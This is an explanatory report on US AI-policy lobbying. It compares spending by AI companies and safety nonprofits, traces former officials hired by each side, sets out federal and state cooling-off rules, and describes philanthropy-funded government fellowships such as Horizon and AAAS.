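The fairest comparison is between OpenAI and the Center for AI Policy, because their figures cover nearly the same period and both mostly lobbied on AI. OpenAI spent about ten times as much. The gap has probably grown since, because the Center for AI Policy has closed and the three companies' federal spending was 61 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The companies spent about half of their $37 million in 2026.

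ARI is larger than the table might suggest because its $230,000 covers a single quarter. ARI's report used the accounting method that counts only lobbying as defined by the Lobbying Disclosure Act, so the total should not include lobbying of state legislatures. Encode's $90,000 is what it paid the firm TheGroup DC and excludes the time of its own staff in Washington.

### Why the totals mislead

Large companies lobby on many subjects, so their totals are higher than what they spend on frontier AI bills. Google's California filings for 2025 covered 17 bills, including bills on social media warning labels and algorithms that make health care decisions. It took a public position on only one of them, about online age verification. Its total of nearly $700,000 doesn't show how much it spent on any one bill or, in most cases, which side it was on.

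But that sum is also incomplete. The Markup found that Google had emailed small business owners, including one in Rhode Island, asking them to sign a petition against AB 566, the browser bill. The petition carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council, which Google helps fund. Google reported no payment to the council for lobbying in California. The bill's author, Josh Lowenthal, learned about the emails from a reporter.

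Google reported paying the California Chamber of Commerce almost $100,000 and TechNet $2,500 for lobbying that year. Both groups wanted changes to SB 53, but they also lobby on hundreds of other bills, so the payments do not show that Google paid them to work on this one.

Trade groups can also take positions that some of their members don't share. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence, describes OpenAI as a partner of both TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but OpenAI now treats the core of both laws as a national standard. A critic could reasonably suspect that OpenAI was letting others do its lobbying. The company may also have changed its mind, or had little say over what the association did.

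Another weakness of federal figures for "AI lobbying" is that a firm reports one sum for each client, along with a list of issues, so an analyst has to decide how much of the sum counts as AI. For instance, Congress.wiki divides each amount evenly among the issues in the filing, as though lobbyists spent equal time on each.

Lobbyists also have good reason to mention AI whenever they can. Mike Hettinger, whose lobbying firm gets more than 30 per cent of its federal revenue from AI, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* that the term makes people in Congress "jump". The article connects AI lobbying to energy costs, data centres, children's safety and jobs, so much of the $130 million is probably unrelated to whether a developer must publish a safety plan.

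Headcounts have the same problem. According to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI at least once in 2025. Dividing the $130 million among them gives about $37,000 each, but that calculation is too simple because many of them work directly for companies and earn none of the money paid to firms. Most of the 3,500 presumably spend only a small part of their time on AI. The number is more useful as a measure of how many people might notice a bill and warn their clients about it.

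Adding lobbying figures can count the same money twice. An organisation that employs its own lobbyists includes what it pays outside firms in its federal total, and the firms report the same payments as income. Legis1 lists $600,000 from OpenAI to the law firm DLA Piper and $590,000 to another, Akin Gump. Adding both to OpenAI's $5.33 million would probably overstate its spending by more than $1 million. Legis1 also describes the DLA Piper work as "AI safety", so a keyword search for safety lobbying would also return that OpenAI payment.

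The safety groups' totals are also too low, perhaps by a larger proportion, because much of their staff's work never has to appear in a lobbying report. Jurkovic estimates that they have 15 full-time staff in California. At an assumed salary of $80,000 each, those staff would cost $1.2 million a year, more than Google reported spending on lobbying in California for most of 2025. This doesn't show that the groups outspend Google, because the estimate is shaky and for a different year, and Google also has lawyers and policy staff whose work does not count as lobbying. But comparing lobbying reports alone could make the groups seem several times smaller than they are.

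### Which side is industry on?

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic, whose spending is part of the $7.5 million total, supported SB 53 and gave $20 million to Public First Action. A person familiar with the matter told Axios in June 2026 that the company had not given the group any more money.

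Companies that oppose strict rules also disagree with each other. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz appear to increasingly disagree over state laws. Andreessen Horowitz has long argued against state AI legislation, and the American Innovators Network opposed Illinois' SB 315 and the RAISE Act. OpenAI supports some of the state laws. Andreessen Horowitz's two founders have each given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that has tried to please both companies. It has published friendlier messages about some of the laws OpenAI supports while still paying to help candidates who oppose strict regulation.

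Supporters of AI regulation have substantial money when election spending is counted. Public First Action's $80 million is more than twice what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026. But Encode and the Secure AI Project cannot use that money to lobby in Sacramento, and the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz alone contributed $50 million to the other side.

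Steinhauser is closer to the truth about ordinary lobbying. Companies are well ahead of the safety groups in every available figure, and none of the problems with the data seems big enough to reverse that in Washington. There is too little evidence to say how large the gap is in the states.

### Firms that work for both sides

A contract lobbying firm can have clients who disagree. Public Citizen found that companies, trade associations and nonprofits often hire the same lobbyists, so it counts each lobbyist-client pairing as well as each lobbyist. If a firm represents both an AI company and a safety group, its total income from AI work shows how much business it has but not which policy it favours.

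Some people who work on AI policy claim that OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund shared a lobbying firm in 2024 and that some of its lobbyists worked for both. Federal filings confirm only part of this. Akin Gump's registration for OpenAI took effect on 21 November 2023 and names four lobbyists: Ed Pagano, Reginald Babin, Hans Rickhoff and Casey Higgins. DLA Piper had started lobbying for OpenAI in October 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Akin Gump to Lobby in DC on ‘Hard’ Regulation Task* (2023).

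OpenAI therefore had at least two outside firms by the start of 2024. The Action Fund had registered in September 2023 to lobby with its own staff, but it could also have hired a firm. Confirming the claim would require a registration in which one of OpenAI's firms names the Action Fund as its client. A lobbying firm must file a separate registration for each client and list the lobbyists on it, so comparing the names on the two forms would confirm or refute the claim.

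Even if true, the claim would not show that the firm worked against either client. Akin Gump described its work for OpenAI as "legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence", which could cover almost anything in AI policy, and federal forms don't list positions on bills. For example, a company and a safety group might both want Congress to fund government testing of AI models and disagree only about a California bill that the firm never worked on.

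Sharing a firm could still hurt a small nonprofit, because if the two clients came into conflict, the firm would have an obvious reason to keep the one that paid more. A nonprofit can reduce this risk by checking a firm's client list before hiring it. In Washington, these lists are public and free to search.

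## Whom have the groups hired from government, and what rules apply to them?

Federal lobbying registrations must list any job in Congress, and any senior job in the executive branch, that a lobbyist held in the previous 20 years. They don't have to include the date the lobbyist left. Most of the rules on lobbying by former officials last only a year or two, so the form alone may not show whether a lobbyist is still restricted.

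Some former legislators lead or represent AI safety nonprofits, and some former aides join their staff. The nonprofits also pay lobbying firms that employ former aides. The table lists some of the better-documented cases. The dates for legislators are public record, but staff pages and filings often give no dates for aides, so some entries use the nearest event with a known date.

| Person | Role in advocacy | Earlier public role | Left that role | In advocacy by |
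|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Carson | President, ARI | US representative, then Pentagon official | 2005 (House), 2016 (Pentagon) | 2023 |
| Greg Curtis | Utah lobbyist, Secure AI Project | Speaker of the Utah House | About the end of 2008 | Early 2026 |
| Chris Stewart | Contract lobbyist, AI Policy Network | US representative | September 2023 | April 2025 |
| Doug Calidas | Head of government affairs, ARI | Chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar | No date given | October 2024 |
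| Nathan Calvin | General counsel, Encode | Fellow, Senate Judiciary Committee | By early 2024 | Early 2024, at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
| Seve Christian | California policy director, Encode | Lead aide on SB 53 | 2025 or early 2026 | April 2026 |
| Andrew Doris | Analyst and lobbyist, Secure AI Project | Fellow for Senator Bob Casey | By January 2025 | October 2025 |
| Brian Waldrip | Government relations director, Center for AI Policy | House legislative director and committee aide | No date given | 2024 |
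| Riki Parikh | Policy director, Alliance for Secure AI Action | Aide to two US senators | No date given | December 2025 |

### Former legislators

Carson represented Oklahoma in the House as a Democrat from 2001 to 2005, leaving 18 years before ARI was founded. He later served as Under Secretary of the Army and acting Under Secretary of Defense, and then ran the University of Tulsa. Calling him a "former congressman" is accurate but could easily suggest that he left Congress much more recently.

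ARI's other former congressman is Tim Ryan, an Ohio Democrat who left the House in January 2023, the year ARI began. He once chaired the House subcommittee that sets Congress's budget. He sits on ARI's board of advisers, whose members have no official authority over the group's decisions, according to ARI.

Former Utah House Speaker Greg Curtis also lost his seat long ago, in the 2008 election, and the Secure AI Project hired him 17 years later. Most people would not call that a revolving door if he had worked in an unrelated field in between.

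Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, resigned from the House in September 2023. In April 2025 his firm, Skyline Capitol, registered to lobby for the AI Policy Network, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligence. The registration lists Stewart and two of his former aides. His one-year ban on lobbying former colleagues had ended about seven months earlier. The network spent $85,000 on Skyline in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Legis1.

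Stewart is also a registered lobbyist for two AI companies, Polygraf AI and Virtualitics, according to Fang's *Members of Congress Increasingly Take Jobs as AI Lobbyists*. He would therefore appear in counts of former members who lobby for the AI industry as well as counts of those who lobby for the safety groups.

### Former aides on staff

Seve Christian went from lead aide on SB 53 to working for one of the bill's sponsors, the closest move in the table in both time and subject. SB 53 dates from 2025, and the Washington Examiner had reported the move by April 2026, so the gap was probably a few months at most.

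Two sources describe Nathan Calvin's government work differently. The Washington Examiner reports that Encode's vice president of state affairs, which is Calvin's title, worked in the office of Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat. Encode's *Nathan Calvin* says he spent a year on the Senate Judiciary Committee as a technology policy fellow. Both could be true, because Padilla sits on that committee and senators have their own staff there, but only the Examiner reports the link to Padilla.

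Calvin worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund between leaving the Senate and joining Encode. Brian McGrail, Encode's senior policy counsel, also worked there, and has been a senior adviser to the Deputy Secretary of Commerce. Encode therefore recruited both men from another advocacy group rather than directly from government.

Andrew Doris, who lobbied for the Secure AI Project in Utah, had been a National Security Fellow for Senator Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat. His Defense Priorities profile, *Andrew Doris*, lists work in Casey's office on reforming the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and a later job at FP Analytics, a research firm. Casey left office in January 2025, nine months before Doris registered as a lobbyist in Utah.

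Brian Waldrip had a longer career in Congress. Center for AI Policy's *Brian Waldrip* describes him as a former legislative director for a senior member and a former House transportation committee employee, and Legis1 lists more than 16 years in the House. Neither source gives the date he left. He had also lobbied on higher education, science and transport outside government, so he may have held several jobs between leaving Congress and joining the Center for AI Policy.

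ARI's staff page lists 36 people, including one non-resident fellow. By a rough count, seven of them have worked in Congress: Carson and six former aides. Two of the aides, Doug Calidas and chief of staff Blair Mallin, worked for Senator Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Another, Mitch Kominsky, was a technology policy counsel to Senator John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican. About nine more people list jobs in federal agencies or the military. Including interns and consultants would add two or three to the total.

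The groups also hire from industry. ARI's vice president of communications, Chris MacKenzie, held a senior communications job at the Chamber of Progress, the trade group that opposed SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He had also worked for three Democratic members of the House. A headline writer could present him as a Democratic operative or as a convert from the technology lobby, depending on which jobs the writer emphasized.

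ARI's report to the U.S. Senate for the third quarter of 2024 lists two in-house lobbyists, Calidas and Satya Thallam, a former chief economist of the Senate homeland security committee. ARI's staff page still lists Calidas but not Thallam, who has presumably left.

### Contract firms

ARI has hired at least four outside lobbying firms. According to Legis1, it has paid $600,000 to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, $240,000 to Mindset Advocacy and $140,000 to Navigators Global. ARI's outside lobbyists have included Patrick Hayes, a former chief of staff to Senator Joe Manchin, and Lisa Kountoupes, who handled House relations for a past presidential administration, according to ProPublica. Calidas is also a former Manchin aide, having served as his chief counsel.

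The fourth firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, has two lobbyists, Jonathan Hale and Narda Jones. According to the firm's registration for ARI, both worked for Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and for the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's AI legislation. Jones had also been chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission. The registration contradicts Legis1, which describes the two as having "no prior congressional experience" and concludes that ARI was betting on technical expertise instead of connections.

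The dates also differ. Legis1 says ARI retained the firm on 9 January 2026. The registration took effect on 19 November 2025, but Hale signed the form on 11 March 2026. An earlier version of the form that left the job histories blank would explain both discrepancies, though that is a guess.

Legis1 is also wrong, or at least incomplete, when it says the Center for AI Policy used only in-house lobbyists. ProPublica lists an outside engagement whose lobbyists included Mark Williams, a former chief of staff to two Republican House members, and a man who had worked for a rules committee. The filings spell the second man's name in two ways, so he appears twice, and an automated count of former aides would treat him as two people.

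The AI Policy Network seems to have the team most evenly split between the parties. A federal *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed in April, gives the network's address in Dover, Delaware, and includes the same sentence about superintelligence as Skyline's registration. Many companies use that address, but the wording and the names make it very likely that the report is the network's. It lists six lobbyists. Stewart and three others come from Republican offices, and the other two from Democratic ones, including those of Senators Richard Blumenthal and John Fetterman.

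State registers contain less information about careers. The Virginia Public Access Project's *The Alliance for Secure AI Action* shows that Riki Parikh registered to lobby in Virginia on 11 December 2025. It lists his job title, telephone number and lobbying subject, but not his past work for Senators Mark Warner and Michael Bennet or at the Department of Homeland Security. His work for Warner, who represents Virginia, would be relevant to anyone studying connections there. Because past jobs are also missing for lobbyists in Nebraska and Tennessee, it is hard to say how many former aides work at the firms the groups hired in those states.

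### The federal cooling-off rules

A cooling-off period temporarily bars former officials from lobbying specified former colleagues. For Congress, most of the law is in 18 U.S.C. § 207, a federal criminal statute, and the Senate adds its own rules.

| Who leaves | Offices they may not lobby | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Senator | All of Congress | Two years |
| House member | All of Congress | One year |
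| Senate aide paid $130,500 or more | The whole Senate | One year |
| Senate aide paid less | Their former office, committee or party leadership | One year |
| House aide paid $130,500 or more | Their former office, committee or party leadership | One year |
| House aide paid less | None | No waiting period |
| Senior executive-branch official | Their former agency | One year |

The pay threshold for aides is 75 per cent of a member's salary. Members earn $174,000, so the threshold for 2026 is $130,500 a year, or $10,875 a month, according to the House Ethics Committee's *The 2026 Outside Earned Income Limit* (2026). Aides reach it if they earn at that rate for at least 60 days in their last 12 months. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Employment Negotiations and Recusal Quick Reference* (2020) gives the same figure for 2020. The threshold has not changed because Congress has kept blocking its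 own pay rises. Inflation has pushed up other salaries in the meantime, so the rules probably now cover aides of lower rank than they used to.

A bonus can put a House aide over the pay threshold if the office pays it by raising the aide's monthly salary for two months. The House does not count a bonus paid as a lump sum.

A well-paid aide to a senator may not lobby any senator for a year after leaving the job, whereas a House member's aide on the same salary is barred only from lobbying the member they worked for and that member's staff. The ban is broader for House committee aides, who may not lobby the committee's current members or staff, or any member who sat on it during the aide's last year there, even on matters outside the committee's work.

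Junior House aides face no restrictions, but a Senate rule, not the criminal statute, bars lower-paid Senate aides from lobbying the office they worked for (State and Federal Communications, 2023).

The bans cover more than what most people call lobbying. The House Ethics Committee's *Negotiations for Future Employment and Restrictions on Post-Employment for House Staff* (2024) says that former aides may not schedule a meeting for someone else with an office covered by their ban. Sitting silently in such a meeting may also break the law, because officials can take a person's presence as an attempt to influence them. The Justice Department has said much the same about joining a conference call without giving a name, since former colleagues would recognise the voice.

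However, a former aide may advise a lobbying campaign from the first day. They can explain how an office makes decisions, suggest whom to approach and help write the arguments, as long as nobody uses their name with the closed office. The committee reasons that officials can't be swayed by someone they don't know is involved. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves a new employer free to use most of what the aide knows.

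Being a nonprofit does not exempt an advocacy group's employees from the waiting period. The House memo lists exemptions for employees of universities, charitable hospitals and medical research organisations who speak for their employer, but none for employees of 501(c)(4)s or of charities in general. A former aide above the pay threshold could therefore join a university's AI policy centre and immediately lobby their old office for the university, but would have to wait if they joined Encode.

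Before they leave, aides above the threshold must also tell their chamber's ethics committee within three business days of starting job negotiations, and they must recuse themselves from matters that pose a conflict. In one of the House committee's examples, an aide who has accepted a job with an interest group must refuse when the group asks her to help set up a meeting between its lobbyist and her boss. Staff notices are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to find out when a nonprofit began recruiting someone.

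The executive-branch rule applies to fewer people. The pay threshold has been $197,220 since January 2026, according to USDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department (2026) tells its senior staff that for a year after leaving they may not contact their old agency on any matter in which someone wants official action, but they may help behind the scenes. Longer bans, including a lifetime one, apply to particular matters involving specific parties, such as a contract or a lawsuit. A frontier AI bill would not normally count as such a matter, so a former Commerce official could lobby Congress for a safety group immediately.

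The U.S. Senate has published lists of former staff under the ban, with each person's office and the ban's start and end dates, so it is sometimes easy to check whether the ban applied to a particular person. An entry for Calidas, for example, would show when he left Klobuchar's office and whether he was still barred from lobbying senators when he joined ARI. Part or all of the one-year ban may have passed while he was a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center.

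### Two worked examples

Suppose the Model Safety League, the invented nonprofit from the filing example, hires a senator's legislative director who earned $150,000 and left the Senate payroll on 31 December 2025. She may not contact any senator or Senate employee to seek official action for the League until the end of 2026.

Federal law does not stop her from lobbying a state legislature immediately. The House committee says this explicitly for House aides, and the ban on lobbying by former Senate aides covers only the Senate. In the first week of January 2026, she could register in Nebraska, pay the $300 fee and ask a state senator to introduce a frontier AI bill. But if she then emailed an aide to one of Nebraska's US senators asking for support for a federal version, she could be committing a crime.

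She could also lobby the House that week and coach the League's other lobbyists before they visited the Senate. Being unable to lobby the Senate for a year would make her less useful to the League, but much less so than the phrase "lobbying ban" suggests. It might make almost no difference to a group that works mainly in the states.

The start date of her one-year ban depends on when she left the payroll. If the senator's office had kept her on the payroll until 31 January 2026 to pay for unused leave, the ban would have started then, even if she had stopped working before Christmas. The House committee applies this rule to its own staff, and the Senate's published start and end dates suggest that the Senate counts in much the same way.

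If the League hired a legislative assistant who had earned $70,000 working for a House member, he could lobby his former boss the next day. The House committee's memo includes almost exactly this example. If he had worked for a senator, he could not lobby that senator's office for a year, but he could lobby the other 99.

The law uses salary as a stand-in for influence, so a junior aide who wrote most of an AI bill may lobby sooner than a chief of staff who barely read it. This rule is easy to administer, but it suits AI policy badly because in many offices the person who knows the subject is likely to be young and not very well paid.

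### The rules in the five states

Each state has its own cooling-off rules, and those for legislators differ widely. This outline describes the rules as of the mid-2020s. States amend them fairly often, so anyone planning a move should check the current statute.

California makes former legislators wait a year before lobbying the Legislature for pay. If they resign partway through a session, the year starts when the session ends. The statute also covers many executive-branch officials but not ordinary legislative aides, so Christian could have started lobbying Wiener's office for Encode immediately after leaving it.

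New York is much stricter. Former legislators and their former staff must wait two years before they can lobby the legislature for pay. If an aide had helped Alex Bores with the RAISE Act and joined Encode when Hochul signed it in December 2025, the aide could not do the equivalent of Christian's job in Albany until the end of 2027, but could work for Encode in Sacramento instead.

Utah and Tennessee make former legislators wait a year before lobbying, and neither rule seems to cover ordinary legislative aides. Nebraska has long been one of the few states with no waiting period. Unless the Legislature has changed the law, a Nebraska senator could leave office in January and register as a lobbyist for the Secure AI Project the same month.

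| Invented move | When paid lobbying of the former legislature could start |
|---|---|
| California legislator | After one year |
| California legislative aide | At once |
| New York legislator or legislative aide | After two years |
| Utah or Tennessee legislator | After one year |
| Nebraska legislator | At once |

None of these bans affected the groups' best-known state hires. Curtis had left office too long ago for a ban to apply, and California's law did not cover Christian. Doris and Parikh came from the US Senate, whose restrictions do not cover state lobbying. ARI is recruiting a dozen people for state work and could lawfully fill most of those posts with aides who have just left Congress.

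State bans also generally cover lobbying only in that state. A former Tennessee legislator who has to wait a year to lobby there can still lobby in Nebraska or Washington, D.C. This helps groups that promote similar bills in several states, since they can use a new hire's experience elsewhere during the ban.

### Whom the AI industry has hired

AI companies recruit from the same places on a larger scale. In August 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* counted more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who had moved to the AI industry, including to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

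The project ran targeted searches for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. It judged seniority from their titles and the scope of their work, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. The searches may have missed people, so the true number could be well above 100. The count also leaves out officials from other administrations and anyone who worked only in Congress.

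In other ways the count is broad. "AI company" includes chip makers, defence firms, investors with prominent stakes in AI start-ups and consultants with AI clients. People count even if they do not lobby or work on policy. The project acknowledges that the Trump administration pushed some non-political officials out of government, but thinks they could have found jobs elsewhere. It looked only at the last Democratic administration because it is interested in people who might return to power under a future Democratic president.

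Fang's article on former members of Congress draws on ethics and lobbying disclosures to give nine examples of people with ties to AI companies or their lobbyists, but it does not count the total. The examples include Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic representative who lobbies for OpenAI, and Jeff Miller, a former Republican representative who lobbies for Palantir. Fang also says that AI firms have hired hundreds of former officials, but he names only a handful.

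The cooling-off law may explain some of the job titles on Fang's list. Richard Burr left the Senate in January 2023 and had only recently registered as a lobbyist when Fang wrote, which fits the two-year ban. Laphonza Butler and Kyrsten Sinema left around the end of 2024, so the ban still applied to them. Butler became a consultant to OpenAI, and Sinema became a senior adviser at the law firm Hogan Lovells. Former senators can take jobs like these immediately, as long as they don't contact Congress for a client.

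OpenAI has also been hiring for policy work in the states, where the safety groups have had most of their success. In January 2026 it made Ann O'Leary its vice president of global policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). She had been Governor Newsom's chief of staff, but had left his office about five years earlier and had since worked at a law firm.

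In September the company added three people for state policy. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) names Jessica Schumer, who will cover the Northeast, and Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who will cover the Southeast. Schumer was chief of staff of the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, and her father, Chuck Schumer, leads the Senate's Democrats. Both hires came most recently from other technology companies, Amazon and Meta, so their latest move, like Calvin's and McGrail's at Encode, was between employers on the same side.

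Comparing the safety groups with the Revolving Door Project's figure would require searching for the same kind of official in the same way. On ARI's staff page, only Mallin clearly fits, because she was director of operations to Samantha Power, who ran the US Agency for International Development under Biden. A few others at ARI, and McGrail at Encode, might qualify, depending on their dates and seniority. Even counting all of them, the two groups would have fewer than ten such people in total.

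That is a big gap in numbers, but the industry's employers are also much bigger. ARI and Encode list 46 people altogether, while Amazon alone employs more than a million. Former officials may well make up a larger share of the staff at a small policy group than at a technology company, which also needs people to run things like warehouses and data centres. A fairer comparison would look only at each side's policy and lobbying staff. Those staff are fairly easy to identify from the groups' staff pages, but a researcher would have to piece together the companies' teams from lobbying filings, press reports and individual biographies.

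## How does philanthropic money place policy staff inside government?

Nathan Calvin, now at Encode, and Andrew Doris, now at the Secure AI Project, both held Senate fellowships before they went into advocacy. A policy fellow usually spends a year or two doing the work of a legislative aide or agency analyst, often paid by a scientific society or a foundation. The office gets a specialist without paying for one, and the programme's funder decides which kinds of specialist to offer.

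### The Horizon fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs the best-known fellowship in AI policy. It places people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. According to its job advertisement from early 2026, Horizon had made more than 80 placements since 2022 and expected another 35 fellows that year.

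Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) includes the call for the 2027 cohort, which describes how the fellowship works. Horizon chooses fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. From January to March, they train part-time in memo writing, policy analysis and the workings of the federal government. In April and May they apply to host offices, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. The offices decide whom to take, but only from the people Horizon has already chosen. Nearly all fellows find a place. The host office then directs their work, and Horizon pays them.

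Horizon pays ordinary fellows a base salary of $130,000 and senior fellows, a level it has just added, at least $190,000. Both also get $17,000 towards benefits. A senior fellow could earn more than the member of Congress they advise. Junior fellows get $78,000 and can go only to think tanks. Horizon pays more in its AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to executive-branch offices to work on AI security, with senior salaries starting at $250,000 (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*).

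Much of the money has come from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. At the 2027 rates, $11.8 million would cover a year's pay for nearly 80 ordinary fellows, if Horizon had no other costs. That sum is also about 22 times what the Center for AI Policy reported spending on federal lobbying in its last year and a half.

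The Silicon Valley Community Foundation has given Horizon millions more through donor-advised funds. Horizon accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists funding for nonprofits. That policy still allows gifts from individuals who own shares in AI companies.

Horizon says that over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs "in policy and government". This figure doesn't separate a job at the State Department from one at a think tank or a group that lobbies, so it can't show how many alumni end up in advocacy.

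### The AAAS fellowships

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, started placing scientists in Congress in 1973, with seven fellows. The program now has more than 4,000 alumni. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) reports 148 fellows in the 2025–26 class, with 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. Six of the 38 belonged to a special AI cohort. AAAS again invited applications for an AI cohort in the legislative branch for 2026–27, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

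The programme may have shrunk. AAAS's *Who We Are* mentions more than 250 fellows a year and a budget of over $16 million, though the count of fellows may include those who stayed for a second year.

AAAS coordinates the scheme, but its partner societies choose and pay for many of the congressional fellows. At the American Geophysical Union, a committee of former fellows and members with policy experience chooses the fellows, according to AGU's *Review Process*. The American Physical Society pays its fellow $88,992, about two-thirds of Horizon's ordinary salary, plus allowances. APS's *Congressional Science Fellowship* says fellows interview on Capitol Hill and then choose an office, where they should expect both technical and non-technical work. Host agencies generally pay for fellows in the executive branch.

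The AAAS and Horizon programmes differ most in who decides what expertise Congress gets. AAAS's partners include geophysicists, physicists and child psychologists, and no single donor chooses the range of fields. Horizon specialises in a few technologies and has relied heavily on one couple's money.

AAAS's *Expectations of STPF Staff* requires fellows to follow the conflict-of-interest policies of both AAAS and the host office. Some other programmes have more specific rules. The Society for Research in Child Development's *Policy Fellowship* bars congressional fellows from working on or applying for federal grants. The Health Policy Fellows programme requires its fellows to step back from board seats before they interview for placements.

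These rules cover a fellow's own finances and outside roles but not what the sponsor wants from Congress, even though many scientific societies lobby for research funding. The waiting periods for former House aides depend on congressional salary, so they probably don't cover a fellow whom the House never paid.

### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Federal agencies can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows temporary exchanges between the federal government and state and local governments, universities and other eligible organisations, according to NIH's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Mobility Program*. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the civil service, expects each exchange to serve "a sound public purpose". OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* rules out assignments that merely suit the employee or get around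 limits on staff numbers.

To borrow someone from a nonprofit, an agency certifies that the nonprofit is eligible and signs a written agreement. The person either takes a temporary federal appointment or comes on "detail", staying on the nonprofit's payroll. The two sides negotiate whether the agency pays all, some or none of the cost. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for two more.

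Borrowed staff may supervise federal employees, according to an archived OPM page, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*. Cusick (2006), who then ran the Office of Government Ethics, reminded agencies in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* that all of the executive branch's standards of conduct apply to people on detail.

Conflict-of-interest law also generally keeps officials out of matters that would affect their own finances or their employer's. A Georgetown professor on detail could not help decide whether Georgetown gets a grant, but he could work on a policy that Georgetown's donors favour, because the law covers financial interests rather than opinions.

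The archived OPM page also says that agencies should not offer permanent jobs to people on assignment or use the programme "to facilitate career changes". Horizon advertises its fellowship as the start of a career in public service, so the Act suits its fellows poorly, though OPM may have relaxed this guidance since. Outsiders can return directly to the organisation that lent them, whereas federal employees on assignment outside government must afterwards serve the government for as long as they were away, under regulations in the eCFR, the online federal code.

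Nobody keeps a good central record of these assignments. Since 1997 agencies have decided for themselves which nonprofits qualify, and they no longer have to send their agreements to OPM. In 2022 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that OPM did not know how often agencies used the programme. To find out which AI staff came through the programme, a researcher has to ask each agency for its documents.

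### The Matheny documents

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) is based on a request of that kind. Jason Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, before he held senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. The documents show that he used the Act to hire Benjamin Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, and asked him to help shape the administration's AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it each month.

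This last detail weakens the comparison with Horizon, because taxpayers, not donors, appear to have paid for Buchanan's work in the White House. Open Philanthropy's role came earlier, when it helped build CSET, where Matheny found his adviser. It gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding.

The article then infers that people with ties to Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, pursued policies that suited the company. Its main evidence is that Buchanan helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and that Anthropic urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep export controls. But Anthropic was brand-new when Buchanan joined the government in 2021. The letter, written four years later, shows that the company liked the policy but doesn't show where the policy came from. National security hawks had their own reasons to want the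 controls.

The article concedes that ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated anyone's opinions. It refers to the "staff" Matheny hired but describes only Buchanan. Buchanan told the newspaper that he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts.

A simpler concern, which doesn't depend on Anthropic, is that Matheny recruited a senior colleague from the centre he had founded. Officials often hire people they know, but an official from a different background would have known different experts, perhaps with different views on China or AI risk.

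### Politico's 2023 investigation and what followed

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarises the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to develop AI legislation, and each of the three had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

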